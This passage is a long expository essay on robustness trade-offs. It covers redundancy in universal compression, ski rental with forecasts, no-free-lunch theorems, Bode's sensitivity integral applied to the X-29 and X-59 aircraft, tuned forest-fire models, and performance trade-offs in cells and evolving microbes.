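A memoryless source produces each symbol independently, with fixed probabilities. Even with two symbols there are infinitely many such sources, one for every possible bias of a coin, so the log₂ N ceiling is no help. The price is still small. For messages of n symbols from an alphabet of d, Boucheron, Gassiat and Ohannessian (2014), in *About Adaptive Coding on Countable Alphabets*, give the leading term of the smallest worst-case redundancy as

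((d − 1)/2) log₂ n.

A rough count explains the formula. The source has d − 1 free probabilities, because the others determine the last one. From n symbols, an observer can estimate each probability to within about 1/√n, and so distinguish about √n values of it. That makes about n^((d−1)/2) distinguishable sources, and the logarithm of this number is the leading term. *Universal Lossless Compression with Unknown Alphabets* describes a rigorous version of this count, in which researchers place a grid of sources over the class and prove that the data can distinguish them.

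For a million symbols, the leading term is about 10 bits with a two-symbol alphabet and about 2,500 bits with 256 symbols, the number of values a byte can take. The more exact formula in Boucheron, Garivier and Gassiat's paper includes a constant that lowers these figures to about 9.6 and 1,520 bits. Spread over a million symbols, 1,520 bits is only about 0.0015 bits per symbol, for data that might take up to 8 bits per symbol uncompressed.

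The redundancy per symbol shrinks because more data give better estimates of the source's probabilities. After k ones in n binary symbols, a standard adaptive code assigns a probability of (k + ½)/(n + 1) to the next symbol being a one. Its early estimates are poor, but later ones are nearly as good as the true probabilities. The first hundred symbols add about 3 bits of redundancy, and the next 999,900 add fewer than 7.

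The guarantee weakens as the class of sources broadens. Suppose the probabilities can depend on everything that came before, as long as the statistics are stable over time. With a finite alphabet, Lempel–Ziv codes, which underlie the ZIP format, still bring the waste per symbol down toward zero for every such source as the message grows. But Boucheron, Garivier and Gassiat cite a proof that no code has a guaranteed rate of decrease for the whole class, so nobody can say in advance how long a message must be for the waste to fall below a given level.

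With an infinite alphabet, such as the positive integers, the waste per symbol from not knowing the source may never fade. Only finitely many codewords have any given length, so any code for the integers must give some integer at least 2 bits, another at least 4, another at least 8, and so on. Suppose a source produces the first of these integers with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. A code built for this source would average 2 bits per symbol. Under the original code, each of these infinitely many integers adds at least one bit to the average (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the average length is infinite. Even for an adaptive code, there is always some memoryless source on the integers that keeps the waste per symbol from falling to zero.

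Engineers can restore a useful guarantee by narrowing the class, for example by capping the probability of each integer, with caps that shrink as the integers grow. If the caps shrink exponentially, the redundancy grows only like (log n)², so the redundancy per symbol approaches zero. Power-law caps shrink more slowly and suit natural language, where rare words together appear often. For these, Boucheron, Gassiat and Ohannessian built a code that comes within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable redundancy without knowing the caps in advance.

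### When the choice is irreversible

An adaptive code can correct its estimates after every symbol, but many designers must commit before they have learned much. The standard model of this problem is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them once for b, and doesn't know how many days the season will last. With hindsight, the lowest cost for a season of x days is the smaller of x and b. Computer scientists judge a rule for when to buy by its competitive ratio, which is the largest ratio, over all x, of the rule's cost to this lowest cost.

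Suppose renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs b. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b. If b is 100 and the season ends on day 100, the skier pays 199 in total, 99 in rent and 100 for the skis. A skier who knew the season's length in advance would have paid 100. The ratio of just under 2 is the worst that any season can produce under this rule.

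A forecast can reduce the cost. The obvious strategy is to buy on the first day if the forecast is for at least b days, and otherwise to rent throughout. This is optimal when the forecast is right, but a skier who expects a short season will keep paying rent forever if the season never ends. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), first presented in 2018, limits this risk with a number λ between 0 and 1.

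- If the forecast is for b days or more, buy at the start of day λb, rounded up.
- If it is for fewer than b days, buy at the start of day b/λ, rounded up.

The skier's cost is then at most 1 + λ times the best cost if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times the best cost however wrong it is. Researchers call the first guarantee consistency and the second robustness. Suppose b is 100, λ is 0.5 and the forecast is for a long season. The skier buys on day 50, for a total of 149. If the season is long, the best cost is 100 and the ratio is 1.49. If the season ends on day 50, the best cost is 50 and the ratio is 2.98.

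Skiers can improve both guarantees by choosing the buying day at random from a suitable distribution. The ratios then apply to the average cost. For a large purchase price, they are as follows.

| λ | Fixed day, forecast right | Fixed day, worst case | Random day, forecast right | Random day, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.27 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 | 1.05 | 10.5 |

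With a fixed buying day, the ratio exceeds 1 by one amount when the forecast is right and by another in the worst case, and the product of these two amounts is always 1. The lower the worst-case ratio already is, the more a further reduction of the same size raises the ratio under a correct forecast. Lowering the worst-case ratio from 11 to 3 adds 0.4, and lowering it from 3 to 2 adds another 0.5.

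Wei and Zhang (2020) proved in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* that no rule can offer a better pair of guarantees when b is large. Suppose a fixed-day rule guarantees a ratio of 1 + λ under correct forecasts, and the forecast is for more than (1 + λ)b days. If the forecast is right, the best cost is b, and a skier who buys after day b, or never buys, exceeds the guaranteed ratio. A skier who buys on day t, at or before day b, pays t + b − 1, so t can be at most λb + 1. If the forecast is wrong and the season ends on day t, the skier pays the same amount, but renting throughout would have cost t. The ratio is therefore at least 1 + (b − 1)/(λb + 1), which approaches 1 + 1/λ as b grows.

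Two earlier papers had given this bound for fixed days. Wei and Zhang derived the new, matching bound for random days by writing both guarantees as constraints in a linear program. In *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover*, Lu, Ren and Liu (2026) proved the same trade-offs optimal in a more general problem, in which a network appears one point at a time and the planner must immediately and permanently select at least one end of every link, for example to place monitoring devices on a road network.

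The trade-off is different in another problem Wei and Zhang studied, where a computer must run several jobs of unknown length with the lowest possible average finishing time. With two jobs, a scheduler that relies entirely on forecasts has an average at most twice the best possible, and one that ignores them and shares the machine equally has an average at most 4/3 of the best. With n jobs, relying entirely on forecasts can make the average n times the best possible, while equal sharing always keeps it below twice the best.

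### Better use of the forecast

Kumar and colleagues' guarantees are set by the least favorable forecast, and some forecasts allow much better guarantees. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, point out that a skier who expects a short season can buy on day b, for a ratio of 1 if the forecast is right and 2 − 1/b at worst. With λ = 0.1, the original rule would wait until day 10b and risk a ratio of 11, with no benefit if the forecast is right. This doesn't contradict Wei and Zhang's proof, which uses only forecasts of a long season. Some long-season forecasts also allow better guarantees. If skis cost 100 and the forecast is for 105 days, a skier who plans to buy on day 106 has a ratio of 1.05 if the forecast is right and 2.05 at worst, compared with 1.09 and 10.9 under the original rule with λ = 0.1.

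But if the skier buys on day b, a very small forecast error can be expensive. Suppose the forecast is for 99 days and the season lasts 100. The skier buys on the last day and pays 199, instead of the 100 they would have paid by renting throughout under the original rule. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, show a further trade-off by letting the skier choose any buying day between b and b/λ when the forecast is for a short season. Buying later in that range gives a better guarantee against small errors, but a worse one on average cost if the forecast is usually right about which side of b the season falls on. If it is right nine times in ten, buying on day b with the best λ keeps the average ratio below about 1.36.

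Benomar and Perchet also describe a searcher looking for an object somewhere along a line, with a forecast of its position. A standard method guarantees that the searcher walks at most 3 times the object's distance from the start if the forecast is exact, and at most 9 times otherwise. The searcher turns back at the forecast position, so if the object is one step further on, this ratio can jump to almost 9. Walking past the forecast position by a random distance removes the jump, but an average overshoot of 50% raises the guaranteed ratio under an exact forecast from 3 to 4.

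A forecast that gives probabilities can also do better than a single number. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026) gives an example in which the season is equally likely to last two-thirds of b or twice b, which is 60 or 180 days if skis cost 90. A skier who rents for 60 days and then buys pays 105 on average. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule with λ = 1/3, the skier pays about 120 on average, whichever of the two lengths is used as the forecast. Kim and Fan calculate the best buying day from the probabilities and then move it, if necessary, into the range from λb to b/λ. In their simulations, this improved performance under correct forecasts by roughly 5–20%, with the same worst-case guarantee.

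In *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, Cui and Dinitz (2026) measure how much more a skier pays than one who knows the true probabilities. Their skier finds the best day to buy according to the forecast, then waits about √b days longer, where b is the price of skis, in case the season is about to end. A cut-off prevents very late purchases. The extra cost is of order √b if the forecast is right and b log b if it is badly wrong, and they prove that any rule with the first guarantee must accept the second. If skis cost 10,000, these orders of magnitude are 100 and about 130,000, ignoring constant factors. Buying on the first day never costs more than 10,000 extra, so a skier who makes near-perfect use of a good forecast risks losing much more on a bad one than a skier who buys immediately.

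### Full generality

The largest uncertainty set contains every conceivable problem. David Wolpert and William Macready studied this case in their 1997 "no free lunch" theorems for optimisation. They assume a finite set of places to search, a finite set of values each place can have, and a search method that never visits the same place twice. They also give equal weight to every possible assignment of values to places. Under these assumptions, all search methods have the same average performance, by any measure based on the values found.

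Suppose a farmer can drill for water at three spots in a row, each either wet or dry, which makes eight possible fields. Whatever order the farmer drills in, even if each choice depends on earlier results, at least one of the first two holes finds water in exactly six of the eight fields. After any set of results, half of the fields that are still possible have water at any given new spot, so no method can use past results to choose a better place to drill next.

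The tie depends on including all eight fields. If the farmer knows that the ground changes between wet and dry at most once along the row, only six fields are possible. Drilling the two ends first finds water within two holes in five of the six, while drilling the left end and then the middle finds it in four.

Compression has a similar limit. If every possible file of 1,000 bits counts as a separate source, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sources, each of which can be identified with certainty from its output. The smallest worst-case waste is then 1,000 bits, the length of the whole file, by the redundancy-capacity theorem. No code can shorten more than one in 1,024 of these files by 10 bits or more. Compression is useful because people mostly store text, pictures and measurements, which are far from uniformly random.

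Some writers have argued from no-free-lunch theorems that fully general intelligence is impossible, and that worries about artificial general intelligence are therefore overblown. AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, replies that such a system would only have to perform well in our universe, whose laws provide a lot of structure. It wouldn't matter if the system did worse than its rivals at predicting random sequences. This is a good answer to the claim of impossibility, since the theorems' conclusion depends on averaging over every possible problem. But a general system could still do much worse than specialists on the problems our universe does contain. How much worse would depend on how different those problems are and how quickly the system can tell which one it is facing.

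## When protection against one disturbance weakens protection against another

Feedback control, used in thermostats and flight computers, often lets a machine cope with unforeseen conditions by measuring its own errors and correcting them. But in a wide class of systems, feedback that reduces the effect of some disturbances must increase the effect of others, by an amount engineers can calculate.

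Delay can make a correction that reduces slow disturbances amplify faster ones. Suppose water takes five seconds to get from a shower's tap to the bather, who keeps adjusting the tap to offset half of whatever error they feel. If the supply slowly becomes 3°C too hot, the adjustment removes 1°C of the error and leaves the bather 2°C too hot. But if the supply swings 3°C either side of the right temperature every ten seconds, each correction arrives half a cycle late, when the temperature has swung the other way, so it adds to the error. The bather then feels swings of 6°C either side.

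The sensitivity function S is the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without feedback, at each frequency. It equals 1/(1 + L), where L is the correction as a multiple of the error. For slow changes in the shower, L is ½, so S is 2/3. For the ten-second swing, the delay reverses the sign of L, so L is −½ and S is 2. Engineers measure frequency in radians per second (rad/s), and one cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s.

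### Bode's integral

Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, published the basic limit in 1945. As Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, state it, a stable linear system whose corrections fade fast enough at high frequencies must satisfy

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm is negative where feedback shrinks a disturbance and positive where feedback enlarges it, so the two areas must be equal. Halving every disturbance over a range of 10 rad/s creates a negative area of 6.9. If the designer spreads the matching positive area over another 20 rad/s, disturbances there grow by 41%. If only 5 rad/s are available, they grow fourfold. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. In principle, a designer could make the amplification negligible by spreading it over an endless range of frequencies, but Emami-Naeini and de Roover point out that this requires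 an impractically large bandwidth.

The tradeoff is worse for unstable systems, in which a small error grows by itself, in proportion to e^(pt) after t seconds. For these systems the integral equals πp instead of zero, so the amplification must exceed the reduction by that amount.

A stick balanced on a palm is unstable in this way. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) shows that p is larger for shorter sticks, which makes them harder to balance. By its formula, p is about 3.1 per second for a light stick 1.5 metres long and about 6.3 for one a quarter as long. The paper also derives a related lower limit on how strongly small errors in what the person sees disturb the stick. With a typical reaction delay of 0.3 seconds, feedback amplifies these errors at some frequency by a factor of at least 2.6 for the long stick and 6.5 for the short one, however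 skilful the person is. These figures assume that the person looks at the top third of the stick. Looking only a third of the way up the long stick raises its minimum to about 15.

### The X-29

The X-29 was an experimental jet with forward-swept wings and small control surfaces near the nose. It was more efficient than a conventional design because it had no heavy horizontal tail pushing down to keep the aircraft level. It was also very unstable in pitch. At its most demanding design point, the growth rate p was 6 per second, so without correction a small change in pitch would double about every 0.12 seconds. The aircraft could fly only with constant computer corrections, and its design teams struggled to meet the military's robustness requirements.

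Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, used Bode's integral to explain why protection against one disturbance can weaken protection against another. In his lecture *Respect the Unstable* (1989), he replaced the real sensitivity function with a simple three-part curve.

- Up to Ω₁, the performance bandwidth, S rises in proportion to frequency, from zero to a peak M.
- Between Ω₁ and Ωₐ, the available bandwidth, S stays at M.
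- Above Ωₐ, the hardware can't make useful corrections, so S is 1.

The areas under ln S for these parts are Ω₁(ln M − 1), (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln M and zero. Setting their sum equal to πp gives

M = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ].

Stein used an available bandwidth of 40 rad/s. The table compares the X-29 with an imaginary aircraft that has the same bandwidth but is on the border of stability.

| Performance bandwidth Ω₁ (rad/s) | Peak for the X-29 (p = 6) | Peak with p = 0 |
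|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.61 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 1.28 |

Suppressing faster disturbances raises the peak, but for the X-29 most of the peak comes from the instability.

Military aircraft typically need a gain margin of 6 decibels and a phase margin of 45°. With these margins, corrections could be twice as strong as intended, or arrive an eighth of a cycle late, before the aircraft became unstable. A peak of 2.0 or less guarantees the gain margin, and a peak of 1.31 or less guarantees both. A design with a higher peak may still have both margins.

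The X-29's design point had a performance bandwidth of 3 rad/s, which gave a peak of 1.73. That peak guarantees the gain margin but only about 34° of phase margin. By Stein's formula, guaranteeing 45° would have required an available bandwidth of about 82 rad/s or an airframe with p below about 2.5. Stein recalled that the design teams had argued for years about what the others were doing wrong. He thought a short calculation at the start would have shown everyone that the aircraft would be marginal.

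In the NASA study *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer rechecked the calculation with detailed models of the X-29. The figure of 40 rad/s was about right, but the limit came mainly from the actuators, which move the control surfaces and began to lag at about 20 rad/s, and from lead compensation, a part of the control law that partly offsets such lags. Stein had attributed the limit to the bending of the airframe and the speed of the flight computer, but the lowest bending frequencies were around 70 rad/s and the computer was fast enough.

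In one of Grauer's models, the available bandwidth was about 25 rad/s with the actuators and a basic control law. Including the pitch sensor and some filters reduced it to 16 rad/s, and lead compensation then raised it to 40 rad/s. The integral was 9.587, or πp, in all three cases. Lead compensation lowered the peak by spreading the same total over a wider range of frequencies, so the available bandwidth depends on the control law as well as the hardware.

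The detailed models were also less robust than Stein's curve suggests. At Mach 0.9, with p at 5.1, the peak under normal control was 2.7 and the phase margin was 35°. Stein's formula gives a peak of only 1.6 for this p and the design-point bandwidths.

### The X-59

NASA and Lockheed Martin first applied the usual military margins to the X-59, an experimental supersonic aircraft with a quieter sonic boom, and found them hard to meet in parts of the flight envelope. Those margins are meant to cover an aircraft's whole service life. Engineers therefore worked out lower ones that suited the X-59 and its research mission, in effect making robustness easier to achieve by covering fewer conditions.

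At worst, the X-59 is about half as unstable as the X-29, with p around 3.1. It wasn't much easier to control, though, because its airframe starts to bend at about 33 rad/s, roughly half the frequency for the X-29. That left too narrow a range of frequencies for the simple lead compensation that had worked on the X-29. Both aircraft used the same model of actuator, so an engineer might have guessed an available bandwidth of 25 rad/s and a performance bandwidth between 1 and 10 rad/s. Where the X-59 is most unstable, Stein's formula would then give a peak between 1.5 and 2.2. A curve Grauer fitted to models of 203 flight conditions gives about 2.7.

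The gain and phase margins were still acceptable when Grauer calculated them directly from the models. He concludes that Stein's formula is useful for understanding the problem but too imprecise for setting limits, which engineers should still do with detailed models and simulations.

### What can change the total

Within the limit set by Bode's integral, a designer can reduce the total amplification by making the airframe more stable, though on the X-29 this would have meant giving up some of the efficiency that justified the design. Faster actuators don't change the total, but they allow the designer to spread it over a wider range of frequencies.

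Some systems don't meet the conditions of the theorem. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give an example in which the integral is −π/2, so feedback reduces disturbances more than it amplifies them. The theorem doesn't apply because the corrections shrink too slowly, only in inverse proportion to frequency. Lags in real actuators and sensors eventually make corrections shrink faster as frequency rises. This would bring the integral back to zero, but the extra amplification could lie at very high frequencies, where there may be little to amplify.

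Disturbances that repeat are also easier to suppress. Muramatsu (2026), in *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer*, analyses a controller that uses time delays to cancel disturbances that nearly repeat, as vibration from a rotating machine might. With suitable settings, it suppresses them over a wide band without amplifying anything else, and the integral is negative, but some amplification returns if the settings are poorly chosen. The integral matches the classical formula for a loop whose corrections fade slowly, as in Emami-Naeini and de Roover's example, so the same caution about real actuators probably applies.

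A more general limitation is that the integral weights all frequencies equally, whereas real disturbances are much stronger at some frequencies than at others. A designer can therefore put the amplification at frequencies where disturbances are weak, but this works only if the designer has predicted the disturbances correctly.

### Designs tuned to the expected hazard

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle describe systems that perform well because designers or natural selection have tuned them to expected hazards. They argue that such systems are very sensitive to hazards they weren't tuned for and to small flaws in their own construction. Their main example is a model of a forest. A forester plants trees on some squares of a grid, and a spark then lands on one square. If that square has a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share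 of the grid that still has trees afterwards.

If the forester plants at random, the best yield comes from filling about 59% of the squares. At higher densities, most trees belong to a single connected cluster, which one spark can destroy. Carlson and Doyle instead added trees one at a time, always in the place that gave the highest expected yield. On a grid of 32 by 32 squares, this produced yields above 90%. The empty squares formed firebreaks, which were closer together where sparks were more likely.

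A smaller example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an owner has 100 hectares of forest and can afford enough firebreaks to divide it into 11 plots. One spark will fall, and the owner believes it has a 99.9% chance of landing in the 10 hectares beside a road. The comparison of three possible plans below ignores the land that the firebreaks take up.

| Plan | Average left if the forecast is right | Largest possible fire | Average left if sparks fall evenly |
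|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 1-hectare plots by the road, one of 90 hectares elsewhere | 98.9 ha | 90 ha | 18.9 ha |
| Five 2-hectare plots by the road, six of 15 hectares elsewhere | 98.0 ha | 15 ha | 86.3 ha |
| Eleven equal plots | 90.9 ha | 9.1 ha | 90.9 ha |

The first plan is the best if the forecast is right and by far the worst if sparks can fall anywhere. It is also vulnerable to construction errors, since a gap in the wrong firebreak would join a roadside plot, where sparks are common, to the 90 hectares behind it. In a randomly planted forest, the average loss doesn't depend on where sparks fall, and a few misplaced trees hardly matter. However, its yield is much lower.

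Carlson and Doyle see the same pattern in other systems. The internet, for example, copes well with the loss of a router but is very sensitive to software bugs. Similarly, training an image classifier to resist one kind of altered image can make it more vulnerable to another. These are analogies rather than measurements, and Carlson and Doyle emphasise that their model doesn't realistically describe any particular system, including forests.

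### The cost of avoiding disasters

The 90-hectare plot is a risk even if the owner's forecast is perfect, since one spark in a thousand will burn it down. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) shows that maximising average yield generally creates this kind of risk. Where sparks have density p, a patch of area s adds p × s to the expected loss per unit of area, while the share of land taken up by its firebreaks is proportional to 1/√s. The total loss is lowest when s is proportional to p^(−2/3), so where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, patches should be 100 times larger. If the sparks follow a bell curve around one point, fires of at least a given size are only about 32 times as common as fires at least ten times that size.

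Newman and colleagues then made the forester averse to large fires. If a fire burns a share s of the forest, the forester values the outcome at (1 − s)^α/α. With α = 1, this is the same as maximising the average yield. With α = −3, losing half the forest counts about 19 times as much as losing a tenth of it, compared with five times when α = 1. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield was 0.904 with α = 1, 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5. The probability of very large fires fell sharply, and for negative values of α the probability of losing the whole forest fell to zero.

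Like the landlord's first insulated pipes, the first reduction in risk sacrificed little, because it started from the optimum. Going from −3 to −5 gave up three times as much yield as going from 1 to −3. Newman and colleagues add that the loss of yield could be larger in other models. They also suggest that the cautious forest would do better if sparks fell in unexpected places, because its largest patches are smaller. They didn't test this, but the middle plan in the table above behaves that way, giving up 0.9 hectares when the forecast is right and saving 67 when sparks fall evenly.

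The forest model has no equivalent of Bode's integral. The middle plan gains far more in one condition than it loses in the other, so it isn't moving a fixed amount of fragility between them. Much of the tuned forest's fragility comes from the decision to maximise the average.

### Trade-offs in living cells

Some biologists have proposed that living cells obey a conservation law for fragility. Science News' *Finding health in fragility* reported a version from the systems biologist Hans Westerhoff, in which strengthening one part of a biological network always weakens another and total fragility stays the same.

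*Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency* (Chandra, Buzi and Doyle, 2011) gives strong theoretical support for a limit of this kind. In glycolysis, cells break down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their activity. A cell uses two ATP molecules at the start and makes four later, so a sudden demand that drains its ATP also removes what glycolysis needs to start. Feedback helps because ATP inhibits an enzyme in the early steps, so these steps speed up when ATP is scarce.

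In Chandra and colleagues' model, a lasting change in demand shifts the ATP level by 1/(h − 1) times as much, where h is the strength of this feedback. Strong feedback therefore keeps ATP steadier, but the system is stable only if

h − 1 < k + 2g,

where k is the speed of the later steps and g is the strength of a second feedback, on a later enzyme. Suppose k is 3, there is no second feedback, and demand rises by 10%. With h = 2 the ATP level falls by 10%, and with h = 3 it falls by 5%. With h = 4 it should fall by only 3.3%, but at that point the level begins to oscillate indefinitely. Biologists had long wondered what these oscillations are for. In this model they have no purpose and are a side effect of pushing the feedback too far.

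The cell can relax the limit by adding a second feedback, which requires a more complex enzyme. With g = 1, this feedback makes h = 4 stable and lowers the smallest possible error from 3.3% to 2%. Doubling k lowers the smallest error to 1.7%, but requires more enzyme or a more efficient one.

Chandra and colleagues also prove a stricter version of Bode's integral, which limits any linear feedback on the first enzyme, however complex. Because the process consumes its own product, the amplification can't spread out to high frequencies, so the cell has to absorb it within a limited range of frequencies. More enzyme widens that range, much as faster actuators would on an aircraft. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* describes a similar effect in a model of cell numbers, where stronger feedback damps slow fluctuations more but amplifies those of medium speed.

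The experimental evidence is weaker. Chandra and colleagues grew yeast in ethanol, starved it briefly and switched it to glucose without oxygen, which should make k low. In some cells, a molecule that tracks the process fluctuated before settling, as the model predicts. It didn't fluctuate this way in cells grown on glucose, and no single cell oscillated indefinitely under any treatment. These results fit the theory, but the experiment didn't measure a conserved quantity, and the researchers acknowledge that such a simple model has limited power to predict numbers.

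Whether robustness is conserved also depends on how researchers define it. *Trade-off of dynamic fragility but not of robustness in metabolic pathways* (2013), a study of computer models of metabolism, found a trade-off in one measure but not the other. Suppose two enzymes have a total fragility of 1, and robustness is defined as 1 divided by fragility. If each enzyme has a fragility of 0.5, their robustness adds up to 4. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, it adds up to about 11, although total fragility is the same.

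In *Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) modelled five simple genetic circuits. They calculated how much the steady output changes when a biochemical parameter changes by 1%, then checked whether they could minimise two such sensitivities at once. They could in three circuits, but in the other two, including a gene that represses itself, reducing one sensitivity eventually increased another. This counts against a universal trade-off between parameter sensitivities, though it doesn't test Bode's integral, which concerns disturbances at different frequencies. A circuit without a trade-off isn't necessarily robust, since a gene that activates itself has none in their analysis but always amplifies changes in the strength of its feedback.

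Kitano (2010), in *Violations of robustness trade-offs*, argues that trade-offs may hold only in systems that are already well optimised. If a design has room for improvement, a change can increase both robustness and performance. In the pump example, a company with a bad pump can replace it with one that works better in every kind of water.

*Performance and robustness analysis reveals phenotypic trade-offs in yeast* found that, across the yeasts compared, high performance went with low robustness for ethanol yield, biomass yield and cell dry weight, but with high robustness for growth rate. The researchers suggest that evolution has optimised growth rate in many environments, but not the yields. If so, the trade-off is missing from the most optimised trait, where Kitano would expect to find it. This is weak evidence against him, however, because a correlation across organisms is a poor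 guide to the limits on any one of them. Similarly, people with larger houses tend to have more expensive cars, even though each household that spends more on its house has less left for a car.

A trade-off between protections can be real and still do little harm. *Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control* studies how feedback controls the number of smell-sensing neurons in the nose. The feedback makes this number insensitive to how many stem cells there are and how fast cells grow and die, but sensitive to the strength of the feedback itself. This is a net benefit if the feedback's strength is steadier than those quantities, or if the body can control it by other means.

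## One general design, several specialised ones, or one that adapts

A designer who keeps extending a single design to cover more conditions may eventually do better to build two specialised designs, or one that adapts. When to switch depends mainly on how much performance the single design loses in one condition for each gain in another, and on how well the designer can tell which condition has arrived.

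### Levins's fitness sets

In the 1960s the ecologist Richard Levins asked why every species isn't a generalist, given that every natural environment varies. He reasoned that adapting to several environments must involve a trade-off, and he studied how the shape of that trade-off affects what evolves (Visher and Boots, 2020, *The problem of mediocre generalists*).

Levins's method works for machines too. Each possible design is a point on a graph, with performance in condition 1 on the horizontal axis and performance in condition 2 on the vertical axis. Levins called the collection of points a fitness set. A design on the set's outer edge, the frontier, can be improved in one condition only by making it worse in the other. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (Donaldson-Matasci, 2008) calls the trade-off weak if the frontier bulges outward and strong if it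 bends inward.

Suppose there are two possible conditions, and each has a specialist that scores 1 in it and 0 in the other. An owner who can't tell which condition is coming could buy equal numbers of both specialists, averaging 0.5 in either condition. The alternative is a generalist that scores equally well in both conditions.

| Frontier | Generalist | Even mix of specialists |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² = 1 (bulges outward) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
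| x + y = 1 (straight) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| √x + √y = 1 (bends inward) | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The owner should buy the generalist on the first frontier and the specialists on the third. Visher and Boots report a similar threshold in models of disease with two hosts, where specialist parasites evolve if a generalist would be less than half as fit on either host as that host's specialist.

The gap widens as conditions are added. If the same formulas apply to ten conditions, the generalist scores 0.32 on the first frontier and 0.01 on the third, while an even mix of ten specialists averages 0.1.

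The best design also depends on how often each condition occurs. If condition 1 occurs 90% of the time, its specialist averages 0.9, well above the even generalist's 0.71. The best design on the first frontier then scores 0.99 in condition 1 and 0.11 in the rare condition, for an average of 0.906, which is less than 1% better than the specialist's.

Donaldson-Matasci adds that the ordinary average applies when individuals in a population meet different conditions at the same time. If they all meet the same condition each year, the population's yearly growth factors multiply, so the geometric mean applies instead. Suppose good and bad years for each specialist are equally common, and a score of 1 means ten surviving offspring. On the third frontier, a family of one specialist type dies out in its first bad year, while a family of generalists multiplies by 2.5 each year. A family that always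 produces half of each specialist type multiplies by 5.

The shape of the frontier also depends on the scale used for the scores. Squaring every score would turn the first frontier into a straight line without changing any design. The comparison is therefore useful only if the scores measure something whose average the owner cares about, such as money or parcels delivered.

### What generalist organisms give up

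Biologists can estimate the shape of a frontier by letting microbes evolve in constant and changing environments. In *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes*, Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023) grew 448 lineages of yeast for about 500 generations, some at a constant level of salt or copper and others at levels that alternated daily. They then drew a straight line, equivalent to Levins's mix, between the average fitness gains of two kinds of specialist, one raised without the chemical and one raised with a lot of it.

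| Lineages from changing environments | Clearly below the line | Close to the line | Clearly above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt (105) | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| Copper (88) | 52% | 39% | 9% |

A lineage halfway along the line does worse in each environment than the specialist raised there. This is a cost of robustness, although Fasanello and colleagues describe the lineages on the line as having no cost. Only a few lineages beat the specialists in the specialists' own environments.

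The copper results suggest that some of these disadvantages are temporary. Specialising in one copper level hadn't reduced average fitness at the other, yet most generalists still fell below the line. Fasanello and colleagues think the generalists had probably adapted more slowly and hadn't finished. But Visher and Boots cite an experiment in which generalists adapted as fast as specialists at first and fell behind later. That pattern fits Kitano's argument that trade-offs appear once a system is well optimised.

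In *Competition constrains parasite adaptation to thermal heterogeneity*, Greenrod, Cazares and colleagues (2026) raised each of two viruses that infect bacteria for 15 days at temperatures that alternated between 37°C and 42°C. One virus initially grew very poorly at 42°C. After the experiment, it reached densities at 42°C about 400 times those of populations raised only at 37°C, but about 1/300 of those of populations raised only at 42°C. The other virus, which already grew well at both temperatures, did as well at each as populations raised only at that temperature. It adapted less well to the temperature changes when it also had to compete with the first virus. *Adaptation costs to constant and alternating polluted environments* reports a separate experiment in which populations raised under two alternating pollutants were at least as fertile in each as populations raised under that pollutant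 alone.

Experiments on specialists can exaggerate the disadvantage of being a generalist. In *An Experimental Test of Evolutionary Trade-Offs During Temperature Adaptation*, Bennett and Lenski (2007) kept 24 lines of the bacterium *E. coli* at 20°C for 2,000 generations. On average, their fitness rose by about 12% at 20°C and fell by 9.4% at 40°C. But only 15 lines became clearly less fit at 40°C, and a repeat test confirmed that one became fitter. The lines that gained most at 20°C weren't the ones that lost most at 40°C.

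A population that lives only at 20°C can lose its tolerance of heat because natural selection doesn't remove mutations that are harmful only at temperatures the population never meets. *The emergence of performance trade-offs during local adaptation* (2016), a review of evolution experiments, makes this point. It found that trade-offs evolved more often in uniform environments than in varied ones, as this explanation predicts. A specialist's weakness in other conditions is therefore poor evidence of what a generalist would have to give up.

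Wild yeasts that can live on many foods show little sign of growing more slowly as a result. In *Genomic factors shape carbon and nitrogen metabolic niche breadth across Saccharomycotina yeasts*, Opulente, LaBella and colleagues measured how fast 853 yeast strains grew on 18 carbon sources, mostly sugars and similar foods. The typical specialist could use four of them and the typical generalist twelve. On each strain's best food, 43% of generalists were fast growers, compared with 9% of specialists. But differences between strains could hide a trade-off within each one, just as rich households can have both bigger houses and better cars even though money spent on one can't be spent on the other. Some specialists may also do best on foods that weren't tested.

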